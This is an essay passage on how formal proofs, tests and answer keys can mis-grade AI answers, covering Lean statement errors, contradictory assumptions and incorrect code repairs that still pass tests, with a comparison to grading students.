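The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement expresses the intended question. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the release's 372 results had complete Lean certificates. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

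*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) checked five collections of Lean problems and their variants. Its programs produced 4,833 findings, but many are only warnings, and copies of the same problem can count more than once. For 398 of the findings, a computer could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample.

Some errors in a problem's statement make it impossible to prove. One question about the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* sets *u* = *y* − 2*x* and gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>*n*</sup>. The source had swapped *x* and *u*; the left-hand side should be *u* + *x*√3. A system that worked out the right solution would still fail the problem because it could not prove the incorrect statement.

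Other faults make a problem too easy. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary language, but its assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

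The wording problem also occurs in Lean. Mathematicians can define a "perfect set" in two equivalent ways and switch freely between them. In Lean, a proof that uses one definition does not count for a statement that uses the other until somebody proves the two equivalent. Anyone can then reuse that equivalence proof, and unlike a synonym added to an answer key, it cannot cause a wrong answer to pass.

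Most subjects have no such checker. Software comes closest, because a test runs a program and checks what it does, so an unusual program can pass. But tests cover only some situations. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 28.5% of the sampled programming tasks had a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. An explanation of why a fly lost its wings has no formal statement to prove or program to run.

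### How far the comparison with student grading goes

A rule-based verifier that rejects "all numbers greater than 2" and an answer key that rejects "mutant gene" both mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Neither kappa nor the false-negative rate *b* shows this error, but Xin's separate counts for each type of rewrite do.

The remedies differ, though. A developer can tell a model to give its final answer as a number without any loss, but a biology teacher who accepted only the word "mutation" would no longer be testing whether students can explain the idea themselves. Students also adapt when their answers are rejected, as they did by rewording them in the exam that allowed several attempts, but a model in training is graded on thousands of answers and changes with each round.

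The comparison fails when the content of an answer is new. The rubric already contained the idea behind "mutant gene". But when GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the physicists' solutions, the physicists had to recheck their own calculations, because reading its answer more generously couldn't settle who was right. Rechecking was feasible because each problem was about a day's work.
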